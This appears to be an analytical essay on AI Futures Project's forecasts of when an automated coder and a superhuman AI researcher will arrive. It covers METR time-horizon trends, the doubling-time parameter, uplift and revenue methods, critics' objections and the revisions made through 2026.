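After the superhuman AI researcher arrives, better research taste can keep progress accelerating by itself only if its value grows faster than ideas get harder to find. At Lifland's central values, doubling software efficiency makes AI's research taste about 19% more valuable, but keeping the growth rate steady would take 24% more research effort. Each doubling of the speed-up from AI therefore takes 20% longer than the last. The exponents behind the 19% and 24% figures are 0.248 and 0.315. Their ratio, 0.79, plays the same role as r, and the loop sustains itself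 only if the ratio is above 1. The ratio is above 1 in 38% of Lifland's simulations.

The model can still reach superintelligence without a self-sustaining loop because compute keeps growing. In the median simulation, going from the automated coder to superintelligence takes five years. Lifland expects a faster transition, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production. In December 2025 he gave a 60% chance that the transition would take less than three years, compared with 43% in the model.

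### Turning a time horizon into a date

The original version of the model estimates when an automated coder will arrive by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. It first converts dates into levels of effective training compute, using a simulation in which people do all the research. This shows how much the time horizon lengthens as effective training compute grows. The model extends this relationship to the time horizon an automated coder would need, which gives the effective training compute required. The full model, in which AI speeds up research and compute growth changes over time, then gives the date when a company reaches that level.

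The required horizon is a guess. In December, Kokotajlo's central estimate was three years at an 80% success rate, and Lifland's was about 125 years.

The current trend is also uncertain. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days over the whole record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. METR's later figure for the period since 2023 was 131 days. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also fitted rival curves to METR's data, and a trend that looks exponential over a few years can later stop being exponential.

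In December, Kokotajlo expected the faster trend to slow again. He thought companies had temporarily sped up progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, they could no longer expand it so quickly. However, he thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the faster trend was the start of the sharp rise his model predicts shortly before AI outperforms people at tasks of any length.

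New measurements may not settle this, because METR is running out of sufficiently long tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, which take people up to 18.5 hours, the 50% crossing lies beyond the data and METR can't locate it with any precision. Measurements at 80% will stay useful only slightly longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was three hours in April 2026, and if horizons double every four months from there, they would pass 18.5 hours in less than 11 months.

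METR has to pay skilled people to complete its tasks, so measuring longer horizons costs more. Kokotajlo feared that METR would have mostly given up measuring them by 2027, when it might matter most whether horizons were growing steadily or rising sharply.

### When each doubling takes less progress

One parameter of the model sets how much progress each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the previous one. Progress here means the increase in effective training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the parameter is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress. If it is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last.

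AI Futures Project argues for a value below 1. Kokotajlo defines an AI system's horizon as the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person. If AI eventually beats people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon by that definition is infinite. A horizon that doubles at fixed intervals never becomes infinite, so to reach that point it must eventually grow faster than exponentially or jump.

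Suppose AI starts with an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026 and the next doubling takes four months. Suppose also that effective training compute grows at a constant exponential rate, so a doubling that requires 10% less progress also takes 10% less time. The table gives the date at which AI reaches each horizon, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Each takes 10% less time | All take four months | Each takes 10% more time |
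|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.4 | May 2028 | May 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | July 2028 | December 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | Around the end of 2028 | September 2031 | October 2038 |
| Infinite | No limit | August 2029 | Never | Never |

Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years delays the forecast date by less than eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last, by more than two years if all doublings take the same time, and by almost eight years if each takes longer than the last. A forecaster who is confident that doubling times will shrink therefore hardly needs to know the required horizon, but anyone less sure needs to know it fairly well.

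The full model is even more sensitive to this parameter. According to METR, changing it can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. One of the developers set it to 0.99 in a public test and got January 2040. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, which include a much lower required horizon than Lifland's, equal doublings delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. The delays are longer than in the example because compute grows more slowly in the model's later years, so the same progress takes longer.

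A later start also makes the rest of the transition slower. A commenter found that the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four when the parameter went from 0.9 to 1. The developer replied that slower growth in compute was probably the main reason, because the transition was equally slow when a different input was changed to delay the automated coder to about 2040.

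### Whether time horizons can carry the forecast

The same commenter objected that nobody knows what a horizon of several years means. It could mean that AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with less. Longer projects also differ from short ones in having more details and more parts that affect one another. The commenter was trying to collect data on how horizons relate to real research speed-ups and had found them hard to interpret. The commenter therefore distrusted any forecast of uplift based on horizons unless it had a simple, robust model or experimental support.

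The commenter also called a requirement of three years, let alone 125, "complete overkill", arguing that AI could automate enough coding to make experiments and research taste the main constraints well before that. One of the model's authors agreed that 125 years was excessive and said this was a big part of why his own figure was lower. Another reader defended the high figure as an allowance for tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and benchmarks tend to miss.

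The argument that each horizon doubling will take less time than the last is also limited. It shows that the horizon scale must stretch as AI approaches human performance on tasks of every length, but not that AI will get there sooner. Faster doublings bring the forecast forward only if the required horizon stays fixed, and it is hard to judge the doubling times and the required horizon separately. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, since he wasn't sure he should keep the same requirement if he switched to doublings that take equal time.

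Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the more practical objection that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend would predict. If every doubling takes four months, starting the example at 15 minutes (roughly OpenAI's internal figure up to July) instead of three hours adds only 14 months. The growth rate matters more, because an internal horizon that doubled only once a year would take 13 years to grow from 15 minutes to one working year.

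Part of the gap comes from OpenAI's strict definition of success. The model also doesn't assume that AI with a one-day horizon on METR's tests can do a day's real work unaided, which is partly why it requires such long horizons. But this defends the model only if the gap stays roughly constant, and Naam's evidence suggests it is growing.

Kokotajlo said he was "quite nervous" about relying so much on METR's horizon measure. He noted that the people who set the human times for longer tasks tended to be more skilled, and that the way METR fits its curve can give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks. He still thought the measure was the best single source of evidence. The main alternatives in December were surveys of experts who disagreed widely, comparisons with the computing power of the human brain, and extrapolations of revenue. The critics show that the horizon trend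 can't support a narrow range of dates. The model's developers accept this, and Lifland's own December range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from mid-2027 to 2085.

### How the forecasts moved

Changes to the model itself have moved the dates as much as new data. At its median settings, the main version of AI 2027's original timelines model put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December model put this milestone, which is slightly more demanding than the automated coder, in December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI has less effect on research before coding is fully automated, partly because the earlier model had assumed that software progress never gets harder. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did counting compute for experiments as an input. The last year came from revised parameters, mostly for the growth of time horizons.

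AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend, and the trend was faster on METR's revised tests. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

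Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change is separate from the faster growth in horizons, and the example above can be used to compare their effects. If doubling times shrink, a three-year requirement and a first doubling of 5.5 months put the automated coder 38 months away. Shortening the first doubling to four months reduces the wait to 27 months, and lowering the requirement reduces it further to 25. If doubling times stay constant, the same two changes reduce the wait from 60 months to 44 and then to 37. The faster trend therefore accounts for most of the change in both cases. Lifland's forecast supports this, since it moved about as far without a lower requirement.

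In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely accepted the criticism of time horizons. They called the method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses", and they doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They kept it as one of three methods and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

The uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders twice as productive (an uplift of 2), that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one estimate at a time.

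| Estimate changed | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

The date of the automated coder depends much less on the required uplift here than it did on the required horizon with equal doublings. Most of the uncertainty is now about the current uplift, which people can at least measure. The table's two values for current uplift come from a METR study, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and from Anthropic's staff survey. They give dates for the automated coder that are more than two and a half years apart.

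The estimated doubling time is uncertain because it comes from two Anthropic surveys of different groups. The surveys, seven months apart, gave uplifts of 1.25 and 4, which implies that the uplift above 1 doubles every two months. The first figure is the median for a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, and the second is an average from a different group. If the first survey had found an uplift of 1.5, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months. AI Futures Project lengthened the two-month estimate to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of deference to colleagues.

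One reader asked how a speed-up could show that a company would rather fire its programmers, since AI might multiply their output many times and still achieve nothing without them. The earlier bottleneck formula supports this objection. If σ = 0.33 between coding tasks, abundant AI labour produces a 20-fold uplift once it can do about 86% of the tasks, but people are still needed for the rest. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the automated share eventually reaches 100%.

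The revenue method links the leading AI company's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it has just built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share the same assumptions about compute and software progress. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased.

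Kokotajlo's fourth check used the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated this at about 65%, later revised to 75%. The scenario placed the automated coder 1.75 years after its publication. At 75% of that pace, it would arrive after 2.3 years, in mid-2027. This assumes that the relative pace stays constant, although Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute and staff to hold progress back.

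The August medians were only slightly earlier than April's. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%. The August forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. Some members may have adjusted their earlier forecasts for government intervention, so the two sets are not directly comparable. The model now included the time needed to train new systems after the automated coder, which made very fast transitions less likely. Early results from a test of research taste had the opposite effect, leading Lifland to raise his estimated rate of improvement in AI's taste by about 10%.

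A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. The two use the same model and much the same evidence, so most of the remaining difference comes from their judgement about the model's inputs and what it leaves out.

The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. This milestone comes after the automated coder, so comparing the new forecast with the April medians understates the revision. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

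The reason for the revision was an estimate, based on METR's assessment, that AI was already making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August it had been one of the measures furthest behind. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80% of the increase across that range, the speed-up from AI alone would be between 1.2 and 2.6 times, and the lower end would hardly justify such a large revision.

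Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from narrowing the range. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, calling for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought errors very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

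In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.
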